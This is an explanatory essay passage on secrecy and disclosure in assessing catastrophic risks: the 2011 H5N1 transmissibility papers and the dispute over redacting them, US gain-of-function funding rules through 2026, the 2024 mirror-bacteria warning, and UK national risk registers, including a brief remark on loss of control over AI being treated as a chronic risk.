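Seven outside reviewers commented on a draft of the National Academies' second-phase report, and two more people oversaw the review. Five of the seven worked at Los Alamos, Livermore, military universities or MITRE, a non-profit company that works for the government. They knew the subject, and some may have been severe critics, but all the reviewers' comments remain confidential, so an outside reader cannot find out what they objected to or whether the committee had a good answer.

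## The 2011 bird flu papers and the attempt to publish them in part

Classified assessments are secret from the start, but in 2011 US officials wanted to restrict unclassified papers on bird flu that two university laboratories had already written. Approved scientists would read the papers in full, and the public would see a shorter version. This kind of arrangement, called need-to-know release, never took effect.

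The virus, H5N1, mostly infects birds and rarely spreads between people. By the end of 2011 doctors had confirmed nearly 600 human cases, and more than half of those patients had died. The true death rate was probably lower, since doctors tend to miss mild cases. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each made the virus transmissible between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both groups. This was dual-use research, meaning that its results could be used for good, by helping health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature, or for harm, by helping somebody make one.

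### Four months of changing advice

The government sent the manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts whose advice is not binding. The board's task, according to its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication*, was to weigh the risks and benefits of communicating the results. This was a small assessment of catastrophic risk, and the board had to do it quickly because both papers were already with journals.

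On 20 December 2011 NIH announced the board's advice to publish the general findings but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The government asked *Science* and *Nature* to comply, a step that CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called unprecedented. CIDRAP is an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota with its own news service, and its director, Michael Osterholm, sat on the board. According to Asia Research News' *The NSABB explains its recommendations for influenza papers*, the board granted that the research had "clear benefits" as a warning and thought publishing only the basic results would keep most of those benefits at the lowest risk.

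Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, disagreed. He told Zimmer, in *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, that a paper without its methods was pointless because scientists publish so that others can repeat their work. He also thought the board had no scientific basis for its fears, since a result in ferrets does not show what the virus would do in people. That is a fair point, but the same uncertainty means nobody could rule out the danger.

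On 30 December 2011, the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that the new studies could undermine a framework its members had agreed on earlier that year, under which countries share flu viruses and receive vaccines and other benefits in return. A country that shared a virus but could not read the research on it would have less reason to share another. The WHO's statement appears in Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *H5N1 transmissable research key documents at 1 Jan 2012* (2012).

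On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days so that governments could discuss what to do. The moratorium eventually lasted a year. In mid-February the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, most of them flu scientists. The group concluded that delaying both papers and publishing them in full would be better than publishing partial versions straight away.

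The US government then asked the board to reconsider. Fouchier and Kawaoka had revised their manuscripts and supplied more data, and Fouchier had explained that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than early news reports suggested. When the board met on 29 and 30 March, its members also heard a classified briefing, which they could not discuss in public. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reported that they voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some further clarification.

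On 20 April the NIH director, Francis Collins, announced that he and the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, agreed with the new advice, according to Akst in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

### Why need-to-know release failed

In December the government had promised to find a way to give the full papers to people with a legitimate need for them. The effort faced several obstacles, any one of which might have stopped it.

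No organisation had the authority to choose the recipients. A list would have had to include public health laboratories in countries where H5N1 was killing people, such as Indonesia, Egypt and Vietnam, as well as vaccine makers and other flu researchers. Whoever managed the list would have had to check hundreds of applicants, settle complaints from those rejected and punish anyone who passed the text on. The journals did not want the job, and told the government that their decision depended partly on how the data would reach responsible scientists. No organisation volunteered at the WHO meeting either.

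American freedom-of-information law was a second difficulty. Anyone can ask a federal agency for an unclassified document it holds, and the agency must release it unless an exemption applies. If NIH had kept the full papers and distributed them, it would have needed a legal reason to refuse anyone else who asked. Classifying the papers would have provided one, but under the 1985 directive on fundamental research, agencies are supposed to decide whether to classify a project before they fund it, and it was doubtful that the United States could classify work done in Rotterdam at all. Classification would also have kept the results from nearly all the foreign laboratories that most needed them.

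US export rules worked against partial publication. Full publication needed no licence, but researchers who agreed to withhold their methods would have accepted a restriction on publication, and so risked losing the exemption for fundamental research. The government might then have had to license each transfer of the methods to a foreign scientist.

Dutch officials told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his revised manuscript to *Science*, because European law controls technical information about certain pathogens. Fouchier argued that the exemption for basic scientific research covered his work and at first threatened to send the paper without permission. He eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April 2012. Erasmus challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013, when a Dutch court held that the research had a practical aim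 and so did not count as basic. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 because Erasmus had received its licence and no longer had a case to bring. This left open whether a scientist needs a licence to submit such a paper.

The attempt at secrecy also came late. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and co-authors, journal staff and reviewers had read the manuscripts. Even perfect control of the remaining copies would have addressed only what Bostrom calls a data hazard, the danger in specific details. Readers of the shortened versions would still have learned that bird flu could be made to spread between mammals, which is an idea hazard.

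The board's March statement, reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NSABB Policy Update* (2012), stressed an "urgent need" for better ways to communicate this kind of research.

### The majority and the dissenters

The board's majority gave three reasons for changing its advice, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. The revised papers did not seem to contain information that would immediately enable someone to threaten public health. New evidence, which the board did not describe, suggested that knowing about specific mutations might improve international surveillance of the virus. And countries could not prepare for a pandemic together unless they shared information freely.

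Osterholm, who wanted the details withheld, disputed the second reason. In a letter quoted by CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*, he called the information the board received "one-sided" and said the agenda was not designed for a balanced reconsideration. Members had heard how valuable the papers would be for surveillance, but nobody had briefed them on how good surveillance was or whether it could detect a changing virus in time to act. If laboratories rarely sequenced viruses from infected poultry, or took months to do it, a list of warning signs would have been little use in 2012.

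This seems to me the better argument about the benefit, though it leaves the risk untouched.

The board's critics could not test the majority's view of the risk because part of the evidence was in the classified briefing. Between December and March, the papers had also been revised, the members had heard secret intelligence, and partial publication had turned out to be impractical. An outsider cannot tell which of these changed the votes. If the last one did, the majority may have chosen full publication over total suppression without concluding that the details were safe.

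Events since then have not settled the matter. When *Science* published Fouchier's paper, the blog emptywheel declared the board's fears entirely unfounded, but publication cannot show that nobody will misuse the paper. Nobody has publicly linked an attack or an outbreak to either paper, which is some evidence against a large risk but very little against a risk of one in several thousand a year.

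### From editing papers to controlling money

After 2012 the US government focused mainly on deciding which experiments to fund, since it was too late to control a result once somebody had written it up. Much of the argument concerned "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property.

| Date | Measure | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Policy on dual-use research | Funding agencies had to review work on 15 named pathogens and toxins |
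| September 2014 | Policy for institutions | Universities had to carry out their own reviews |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | The government stopped new funding for some research on influenza, SARS and MERS |
| 2017 | Framework for potential pandemic pathogens | Health officials reviewed the riskiest proposals before funding them, and NIH lifted the pause |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | The White House merged the earlier rules and widened them, with effect from May 2025 |
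| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | President Trump suspended funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and ordered a new policy |
| July 2026 | Policy for stopping high-risk research | The government banned federal funding for such research |

The first policy came out on 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second review (National Academies, *Appendix B*, 2013). If an agency could not reduce a project's risk enough, it could classify the work, end the funding, or ask the researchers to redact their papers voluntarily, which had just failed with the bird flu papers.

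The 2014 pause followed a series of accidents in federal laboratories, including the possible exposure of staff to live anthrax and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials. Scientists were already arguing about how likely a laboratory was to start a pandemic by accident. Marc Lipsitch of Harvard and Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins estimated it in 2014 by multiplying two numbers:

P(pandemic) = P(a worker catches the virus) × P(the infection spreads widely)

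From the records of American high-containment laboratories, they put the chance of an accidental infection at 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. Published outbreak models gave a 5 to 60 per cent chance that such an infection would spread widely. Multiplying the two gives a chance of between about one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 that a laboratory doing the work would start a widespread outbreak in a given year. After allowing for how many people such a virus might infect and kill, they estimated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

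Fouchier replied in 2015 with an estimate of less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. He gave much more credit to the precautions in his own laboratory, such as sealed cabinets and staff vaccination. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Because both papers were public, anyone could see that the dispute was mainly about whether the general record of laboratory accidents applied to a laboratory like Fouchier's.

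NIH commissioned a fuller assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, which finished a report of about 1,000 pages in 2016. Gryphon divided the work into parts:

1. For accidents, its analysts modelled how a virus could get out of a laboratory and how far the resulting outbreak would spread.
2. For theft and deliberate misuse, they relied on a looser scoring of past incidents and possible attackers, because they had no good data on intentions.
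3. For benefits, they reviewed the literature and interviewed scientists, and described what each kind of experiment contributed to vaccines, surveillance and basic knowledge.

Gryphon mostly reported the risk of a modified virus relative to a natural one because it considered the absolute probabilities too uncertain. This was a sensible way to rank experiments, and a small group stood out, particularly those that would produce a virus both highly contagious and unusually deadly. But officials cannot judge from a ratio whether the underlying risk is tolerable. Gryphon also described the benefits only in words, so nobody could subtract the risks from them. In May 2016, the NSABB drew on the report to advise that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight.

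The 2017 framework followed that advice, and it introduced secrecy at the funding stage. A panel in the health department reviewed proposals before NIH funded them. The department did not publish the reviews or name the reviewers, whereas in 2012 outsiders had known the votes and some of the arguments. In 2019 *Science* reported that the panel had approved new work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that the government was asking the public to accept the risk without giving its reasons.

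### The rule in late 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. NIH told the researchers it funded to check their projects by the end of June and suspended work that met the new definition, according to a notice quoted in the University of Maine's *Research Compliance*. The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy, but they took more than 14 months.

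The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It defines this as research that seeks or risks one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, and that could cause "significant negative societal consequences". Those consequences include information hazards. The policy also covers the creation of mirror organisms, which scientists have warned about publicly in a separate statement.

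Research that only might produce one of the seven outcomes can still get funding after review. The lead scientist and a university panel assess the risks and benefits and write a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous. The funding agency sends the assessment and plan to a single national review body, which should make its recommendation within 90 days. The body must name its members and report on its recommendations every year, though it can leave out anything that might compromise national security. This is a clear improvement on 2017. Intelligence agencies can also give the body information that the public will not see.

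The threshold for this review is a "non-trivial likelihood" as judged by relevant experts, with no numerical definition. Experiments are excluded if experts think harm is technically possible but highly unlikely. That would be reasonable for most safety rules, but here a very unlikely outcome could account for much of the expected harm. Even some supporters of tighter rules thought the wording too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urged agencies to adopt defined criteria. In a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defined its categories broadly and that shutting down such research would make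 it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

The ban would probably have covered the 2011 experiments. Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of such work, reads it that way in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. The ban does not cover research funded only with private money, for which the government says it needs a new law, and it generally does not cover purely computational work.

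The government places few demands on publication. Scientists may have to alert a journal before they submit a paper, and editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's summary, says the policy is not meant to impede publication. Fourteen years after the bird flu papers, officials have still not set up a way to give approved readers the full text of a paper while others see a reduced version.

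The new policy has formally replaced those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, but the 2025 suspension continues until agencies issue their own instructions and the review body exists. The policy gives agencies 120 days for this in one passage and 180 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period, which ended on 17 November. Harvard Medical School still told its researchers to wait for guidance, and said the flagged projects were paused, in a list of regulatory changes that includes notices up to 16 November. So NIH-funded scientists with such projects were still under the suspension in mid-November 2026, and the new review system had not yet handled their work.

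### When the question is secret too

Everyone in the bird flu dispute knew what the board was trying to decide. Governments also assess biological threats in classified programmes, and outsiders may not know these assessments exist. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed several such projects. In one, a Pentagon agency had tested whether a small team could build a germ production plant without attracting attention. The result mattered a great deal for estimating the risk of bioterrorism. Some arms control experts thought that work of this kind came close to breaching the treaty against biological weapons, but they could not object until journalists revealed it.

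There is good reason for some of this secrecy, since a list of the attacks a country is least able to stop would help an attacker. *Evaluating Classified Biodefense Research* (Aftergood 2007) quotes Gerald Epstein of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who told Congress in 2007 that biology should keep its strong presumption of openness, but that this openness could not be absolute because hostile groups were interested in biological weapons. Epstein also said that classified projects made up a much smaller part of American biodefence than many people suspected, though readers without a clearance cannot check this.

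One classified assessment did receive a serious outside review. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked biological agents by the danger they posed. Its analysts divided an attack into a long series of steps, from the choice of agent to the medical response, and gave each step a probability. The department asked the National Research Council to examine the method, and the council published its criticism in 2008.

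The council's committee objected that the analysts had treated terrorists' decisions as chance events. A terrorist who learns that a country has stockpiled a vaccine against one disease can switch to another, so the probabilities depend on what the defender does. The committee advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected this and other faults. Because the flaw was in the model's structure, specialists in risk analysis could have found it without seeing any intelligence if the department had published the method earlier. The department later produced further editions, but their rankings remain classified, so outside readers cannot tell how much the criticism changed them.

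## Mirror bacteria and the decision to publish a warning

Unlike the officials who rank bioterrorism threats, the 38 scientists who assessed mirror bacteria published their case openly, in December 2024. They warned that such bacteria could kill people, animals and plants around the world, and argued that nobody should create them. No mirror bacterium exists, though some of the scientists had once hoped to make one. The group had to judge whether describing the danger would help prevent it or give somebody the idea of causing it.

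### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, a property chemists call chirality. Life on Earth builds its DNA from "right-handed" parts and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would resemble an ordinary one except that all these molecules would be reversed. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) points out that evolution could never produce such an organism, because it works in small steps and cannot reverse every molecule at once.

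On its own, a mirror bacterium would work as well as the natural strain it copied. It would be dangerous to other life because immune systems, predators and viruses recognise or attack bacteria largely through the shape of their molecules, which in a mirror bacterium would be reversed. To make antibodies, for instance, the body first cuts up an invader's proteins and displays the pieces. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies.

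Bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the host. They might not need to be adapted to a particular species, so they could infect a very wide range of animals and plants.

Outside the body, the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to eat them. Mirror bacteria could use fewer nutrients than ordinary bacteria, but Adamala and colleagues thought they could still grow in many natural environments. The researchers could not rule out that mirror bacteria would invade many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Mirror versions of antibiotics might protect some people or crops, but nobody could treat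 all the wild plants and animals at risk.

### How strong the evidence is

Scientists can test parts of this argument with individual mirror molecules, which they have already made. No one has tested how an immune system responds to a complete mirror organism, and the *Science* article gives no probability that one would spread. Michael Kay, a biochemist and co-author, said that "we don't have enough information to make a definitive estimate", IFLScience reported. The authors answered two of the three questions in Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk, what could go wrong and how bad it would be, but not how likely it is.

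Adamala and colleagues dealt with this gap by shifting the burden of proof. They said nobody should make mirror life unless compelling evidence emerged that it was safe. This position is easier to defend for mirror life than it was for the bird flu experiments, which supporters claimed would help scientists spot dangerous strains. Adamala and colleagues saw little benefit in making a mirror bacterium. Mirror molecules may make good drugs, but chemists can produce them without one.

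The burden is heavy, though. Opponents of creating mirror bacteria concede in *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a 2026 Straits Times commentary from the National University of Singapore, that scientists could settle some of the questions only by creating them. British government science advisers have also pointed out that reversed molecules might make it harder for a mirror bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"), a second-hand account on the Russian-language news site KZ24.

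### Who did the assessment

The authors included specialists in immunology, ecology, evolution, synthetic biology and biosecurity. One was Thomas Inglesby, who in 2014 had helped estimate the risk of a laboratory-made flu pandemic. Several worked in China, Japan or India.

Most of the group began as sceptics, and some had regarded mirror bacteria as a long-term goal. Their change of mind counts for more than a warning from people who had always opposed the work, because they were giving up something they wanted. But the sceptics who changed their minds went on to write the article, which does not mention whether any participants remained unconvinced. Readers therefore cannot tell how many experts saw the same evidence and disagreed.

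The article came out in *Science* on 12 December 2024 with a 299-page technical report. The article does not explain who began the project, which officials the group consulted before publication, or how the authors decided what to leave out. Historians can follow the bird flu board through its votes and public statements, but the article gives no comparable account of the decision to publish this warning.

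### The case for publishing

The authors thought that nobody could create mirror life for at least a decade, and that doing so would take large investments and major technical advances. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate among the authors, thought it was "probably quite some ways off". *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years, and The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* estimates 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. Someone with bad intentions could do little with the warning for some time, while governments and funders could use those years to make rules.

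The warning also had to reach researchers who had already begun early work towards mirror organisms, most of whom shared their results openly. A secret report could not have changed their plans or helped funders, who need some idea of which research to refuse. Adamala and colleagues also asked other scientists to look for mistakes and offer arguments missing from their analysis.

The article only outlines possible ways of making a mirror bacterium and gives no laboratory instructions. The technical report, according to its abstract in *Planetary Protection & Biosafety*, covers the feasibility of mirror bacteria as well as their risks. Deciding how much to publish about feasibility was difficult. The case for publishing depends heavily on the claim that the technology is at least a decade away, and critics can't check that claim without knowing which obstacles remain. The same information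 would help somebody trying to overcome those obstacles.

### A stepwise way to decide

Ten months later, *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) proposed a procedure for deciding whether to release this kind of work. RAND researchers wrote the procedure for RAND's biosecurity centre and named mirror life among the subjects it should cover. Matthew Nicotra had also signed the *Science* article.

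1. Before a project wins approval, its lead scientist fills in a short form on whether the work might create an information hazard, who could exploit it, how bad the harm could be and what benefits the information would bring.
2. If the project goes ahead, the team answers 16 more detailed questions within eight weeks of starting, and no later than the midpoint.
3. The team scores the likelihood of harm and its consequences from 1 to 5, averages the answers on each scale, and converts the averages into the final scores for a five-by-five grid.
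4. At the end of the project, the team repeats both forms before publishing. The organisation's leaders then decide what to release, with advice from a panel of experts in difficult cases.

The position on the grid leads to one of four recommendations:

| Risk group | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed with no special measures |
| Intermediate | Do the research, but publish without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive data |
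| High | Do the research, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

Early in the assessment of mirror bacteria, the lead scientist would probably have answered "maybe" to the first question, because most of the group doubted that the danger was serious. By the end, the answer would have been "yes". The analysis would interest anyone looking for a new way to cause mass harm, although only a large, well-funded effort could act on it. Publishing it offered a chance to stop efforts to create mirror bacteria before any succeeded.

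The consequence score would be 5, the highest. If the likelihood score were 1, the study would be in the intermediate group, and the recommendation would be to publish it without the hazardous details. The authors did roughly that in *Science*, though a reviewer might have wanted more cuts to the technical report.

A higher likelihood score could have put the study in the high-risk group and limited it to selected readers. The bird flu papers had already shown how hard it is to manage a list of such readers. A member of RAND's expert panel warned that information is very difficult to control even if only a government receives it. For mirror bacteria, the list would also have had to include most of the synthetic biologists whose plans the authors hoped to change.

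Atanda and colleagues admit that the grid works badly for unlikely but catastrophic events. Their lowest likelihood score covers both "almost no chance" and "very unlikely", which together include probabilities up to 20 per cent in the intelligence directive on which the scale is based. A risk of one in 10,000 would therefore get the same likelihood score as a risk of one in 10. For such events, they suggest comparing expected harms directly.

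A simple version of that comparison asks whether publication prevents more risk than it adds. If the harm would be equally bad whoever made the organism, publishing is worthwhile when

q × r > m

Here q is the chance that well-meaning scientists would create a mirror bacterium without the warning, r is the fraction of that chance the warning removes, and m is the extra chance that the warning leads someone else to create one. Suppose, for illustration, that q is 10 per cent and r is one half. Publication would then do net harm only if m were more than 5 percentage points. But if q were only 0.1 per cent, the warning could prevent very little, and even a small m would outweigh the benefit. The great cost and difficulty of making mirror life therefore weaken both the objection to publishing and part of the case for it.

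The framework is also limited here because its last review takes place before publication, while this hazard will grow as the technology improves. Nobody can withdraw the material released in 2024, so a team in 2040 will still be able to read it.

### Disputes over the warning

Critics can object that 38 prominent scientists have advertised a possible weapon. The idea was not new, and Adamala and colleagues cited earlier discussions of its dangers. But the earlier work had not included a thorough analysis, and a long report by leading experts gives the subject far more credibility. The scientists must reply that researchers working openly might otherwise have reached the same point without anyone asking whether they should. That seems persuasive because some people were trying to make mirror organisms.

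Another complaint is that the warning exaggerates the danger. Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a foundation that studies emerging technologies, discussed mirror biology as a case where public narratives run ahead of the science, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). The Scientist's headline about the end of all life on Earth goes well beyond the paper in *Science*, whose authors wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections across many species and called their analysis "necessarily uncertain". A group that publishes a worst case should expect that headlines will often omit such qualifications.

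Chemists who work on mirror molecules worry that rules against mirror life could also restrict their research. The drug etelcalcetide, which doctors give to some dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of reversed amino acids, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one, according to The Straits Times. Adamala and colleagues recommended no new restrictions on mirror molecules in general, but they wanted controls on some key components of a mirror cell and suggested monitoring purchases of certain materials. Even light monitoring would put some burden on legitimate laboratories.

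Scientists still disagree about how far research towards a mirror bacterium should go, because many of the techniques involved also produce useful drugs. Escher prefers a few narrow red lines to sweeping rules. The Singapore organisers suggest increasing scrutiny as projects begin to combine the capabilities needed to make a mirror bacterium. Their approach would follow the science more closely, but somebody would have to keep judging which combinations were dangerous, and a public list of them would itself be an information hazard.

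### What followed the warning

The scientists who published the warning planned meetings for 2025 in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. The UN secretary-general's Scientific Advisory Board then produced a brief, *Mirror Life*, which called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". The brief recommended international guardrails well before mirror life became possible and a global forum to develop rules. The Straits Times dates it to March 2026, while GESDA, which belongs to the board, gives 2025. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and called for a precautionary global moratorium.

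Related research advanced in 2026, when a team at the University of Minnesota reported an artificial cell, assembled from non-living chemicals, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It was not a mirror cell, and the Singapore organisers do not count it as alive. In January of that year, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued that an AI system more powerful than any then available could considerably shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium. According to KZ24, RAND proposed a strategy in July to prevent anyone in the world from creating mirror life.

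That same month, the US government made the firmest commitment of any funder. A footnote in its policy on high-risk biology includes the creation of mirror organisms in the funding ban. Wain-Hobson, who has long criticised risky virus experiments, called the footnote "excellent". The footnote does not mention the components that the *Science* article also proposed controlling.

Universities that receive federal research funds must also tell their main funding agency each year about any such projects they run with private money, which the ban does not cover. The U.S. Government says it will treat these reports as proprietary business information where appropriate. Officials could therefore know about a university's privately funded work towards mirror life while scientists elsewhere did not.

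The National University of Singapore co-hosted another international meeting on 28 and 29 September 2026. In their commentary, the organisers proposed that Singapore's research funders could announce that they would not support the creation of mirror life. There was no binding global ban at that time.

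## National risk assessments in the United Kingdom and the United States

The scientists who assessed mirror bacteria studied one danger, but a government has to compare such a danger with floods, power cuts and wars. It therefore needs regularly updated estimates of many risks, all made by the same method. Britain has kept a restricted assessment of this kind since 2005 and has published a version of it since 2008. In the United States, Congress first ordered a regular assessment of global catastrophic risk in 2022.

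### How Britain scores its risks

The United Kingdom produces its national risk assessment in two versions. The full version, the National Security Risk Assessment, is restricted. Officials use it within government and share it with local resilience forums, the groups of police, councils and other services that plan for emergencies. The shorter version, the National Risk Register, is public.

According to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), the department responsible for a risk writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that remains plausible after officials discard very unlikely variations. The department then estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, or in the next two years for attacks. The period for attacks is shorter because hostile groups can change their plans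 quickly.

Officials convert the estimates into scores from 1 to 5. They score impact on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and combine the results into one figure. The scale for likelihood and two of the scales for impact are as follows:

| Score | Chance within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
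| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 1,000 | Tens of billions |

To score the risk of an attack, officials weigh how much a hostile group wants to carry it out, how capable the group is, and how vulnerable the target is. Much of the evidence is secret, so outsiders can rarely check the score.

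The UK's risk scoring system works well for floods and train crashes but loses information about catastrophes. The pandemic scenario in the 2023 register involved about 840,000 deaths in Britain, more than 800 times the threshold for the top score on deaths. The lowest likelihood score covers every non-malicious risk with a chance below about one in 2,500 a year, so a disaster expected once in 3,000 years gets the same score as one expected once in a million years. Officials also score mainly the harm within Britain, even when the disaster happens abroad, so a famine that killed millions in Asia could get a moderate score.

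### What the public version leaves out

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, counted 89 risks in the 2023 edition of the UK's public register, up from 38 in 2020. Many of the additions had previously appeared only in the confidential assessment, according to CLTR's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023*.

The UK government still conceals some of the most sensitive scores by grouping similar risks and publishing their average. This protects information that could help an attacker choose a target, but the average can be misleading. If a group contains two possible attacks with likelihood scores of 1 and 5, the average is 3, which represents a chance of 1 to 5 per cent, even though the chance of at least one attack is above 25 per cent.

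Averaging also hides why a score changed. In 2025 the combined likelihood score for conventional attacks on infrastructure fell from 4 to 3, but readers could not tell which kind of attack had become less likely. In the same edition the government removed the scores it had published two years earlier for malicious drone incidents. A few risks have no public entry.

### Criticism before and after Covid-19

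The 2017 register included two scenarios for a new disease. In an influenza pandemic, up to half the population would fall ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 people would die. An outbreak of some other emerging disease would make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100. The 2017 register was still the current edition when Covid-19, which is not influenza, reached Britain and went on to kill more than 200,000 people there. Both scenarios had by then been public for over two years, which gave outside scientists the chance to object, but the government had no strong way to ensure that it heard objections or acted on them.

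In 2021 the UK government asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review its risk assessment method. *Building Resilience*, the academy's 2023 report on the lessons from that review, recommended using several scenarios for each risk, studying how one failure leads to another, and bringing in more outside challenge. It also recommended basing decisions about preparation more on impact and less on likelihood. Estimates of very small probabilities are often poor, so this is sensible advice for deciding what supplies to stockpile. It is less helpful for comparing two catastrophes of similar size that differ mainly in likelihood.

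A House of Lords committee reached some of the same conclusions in *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, published in December 2021. The committee thought the government was too secretive and should publish everything in the assessment that did not pose a direct risk to national security. It also proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a chief risk officer. The government created the post of head of resilience inside the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates its work, and released much more in the 2023 register. From that edition on, the pandemic scenario no longer assumed an influenza-like illness.

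The public inquiry into Covid-19, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. It found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Hallett recommended that governments stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and consider how to prevent emergencies, how several might combine, and whom they would hurt most. She also called for outside "red teams" to look for faults in official plans and an independent statutory body to scrutinise preparations.

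Ministers replied in January 2025, and six months later the UK government (2025) reported on progress. It had set up five standing groups of outside specialists to question the restricted assessment, and three more were due by early 2026. Officials planned to start reviewing the method in late 2025. They were also working with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot to test the country's ability to respond to a wider range of scenarios.

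Specialist review is an improvement because the specialists can examine assessments that the public cannot read. But the department responsible for a risk still scores it, and may not want to admit that it has neglected a danger. The public register also lists the final scores without recording what the specialists disputed.

### The 2026 edition

The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July, along with *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). According to the guide, the register contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. The additions include interference in democracy, a cyber attack on the water system and two kinds of disruption to data infrastructure. Officials also raised the impact rating of a water supply failure to "catastrophic" after finding that it would affect essential services much more than they had thought.

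The UK government gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen its top impact score and a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent over five years, or roughly 1 to 6 per cent a year if the chance is the same every year. The scenario has up to half the population showing symptoms, though the government says the real proportion could be higher or lower. Nearly two years after the inquiry's report, the government was still assessing risks through reasonable worst-case scenarios.

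### Slow risks and artificial intelligence

The register covers "acute" risks, sudden events that need an emergency response. Since 2022 officials have separately assessed "chronic" risks, long-term problems such as climate change and antibiotic resistance that do damage gradually and can make emergencies worse. In January 2025 the chronic risk analysis was still classified, and the public could see only a list of its subjects.

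The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published that July, named 26 risks. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science chose them after consulting officials and outside experts. They then reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures, and mapped how the risks might affect one another. They published an analysis of 25 of the risks. For end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, they said only that the analysis was "under review".

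Officials do not score the chronic risks for likelihood or impact because they think such estimates work poorly for slow, connected problems. That is reasonable for an ageing population but less so for artificial intelligence (AI), which is also on the list. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Jarvis (2026), the Cabinet Office minister, replied in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* that the government already covered AI as a chronic risk. AI is still a chronic risk in the guide to the July edition, where the main example is that it can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch.

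A loss of control over AI could happen suddenly and require an emergency response, which would make it an acute risk by the UK government's definition. Nobody knows how likely it is, but officials also score the likelihood of rare attacks using little evidence. As long as the government classifies AI as a chronic risk, outsiders have no published estimate of this danger to dispute.

### The American law of 2022

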